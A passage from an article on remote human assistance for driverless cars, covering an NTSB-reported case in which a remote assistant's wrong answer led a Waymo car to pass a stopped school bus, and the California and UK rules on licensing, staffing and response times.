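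A remote assistant can also cause a traffic violation without driving the car. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's system prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car illegally drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

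The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. But there is little doubt that the wrong answer contributed, because the car had been the first vehicle to stop and moved off after the reply. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus.

Markey's office sees the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is more convincing when the car can check the advice itself. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But if the car requests help because it is unsure whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could ask a second assistant, or have the car stay put while it still detects a stop arm. Both would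 cause some unnecessary waiting, and the first would need more staff.

### Licences and staffing rules

Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance. In Britain, guidelines from the standards body BSI recommend that a remote operator be as safe as a safety driver in the car, with the same awareness and response time. The experiments on awareness suggest that an operator who has only just connected to the vehicle would find this hard to achieve.

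California's April 2026 rules require remote assistants and remote drivers to have a driving licence and training for their tasks. A foreign licence counts, so Waymo can continue to use staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. The state limits working hours for remote drivers of heavy lorries, but not for remote drivers of cars.

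California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report the average and maximum delay between vehicle and assistant, and to explain how they tested whether their operations can handle it. Since 1 July 2026, companies must also have enough staff to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. If the emergency services tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, the company must pass the instruction on to its fleet within two minutes.

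The 30-second rule addresses the call that was on hold for 53 minutes, but it covers calls from emergency services, not requests from vehicles. A company could answer every call on time and still leave hundreds of cars waiting at dark traffic lights. A limit on how long a car may block a lane while it waits for an answer would address that more directly and let each company choose between hiring more assistants and building cars that need help less often.
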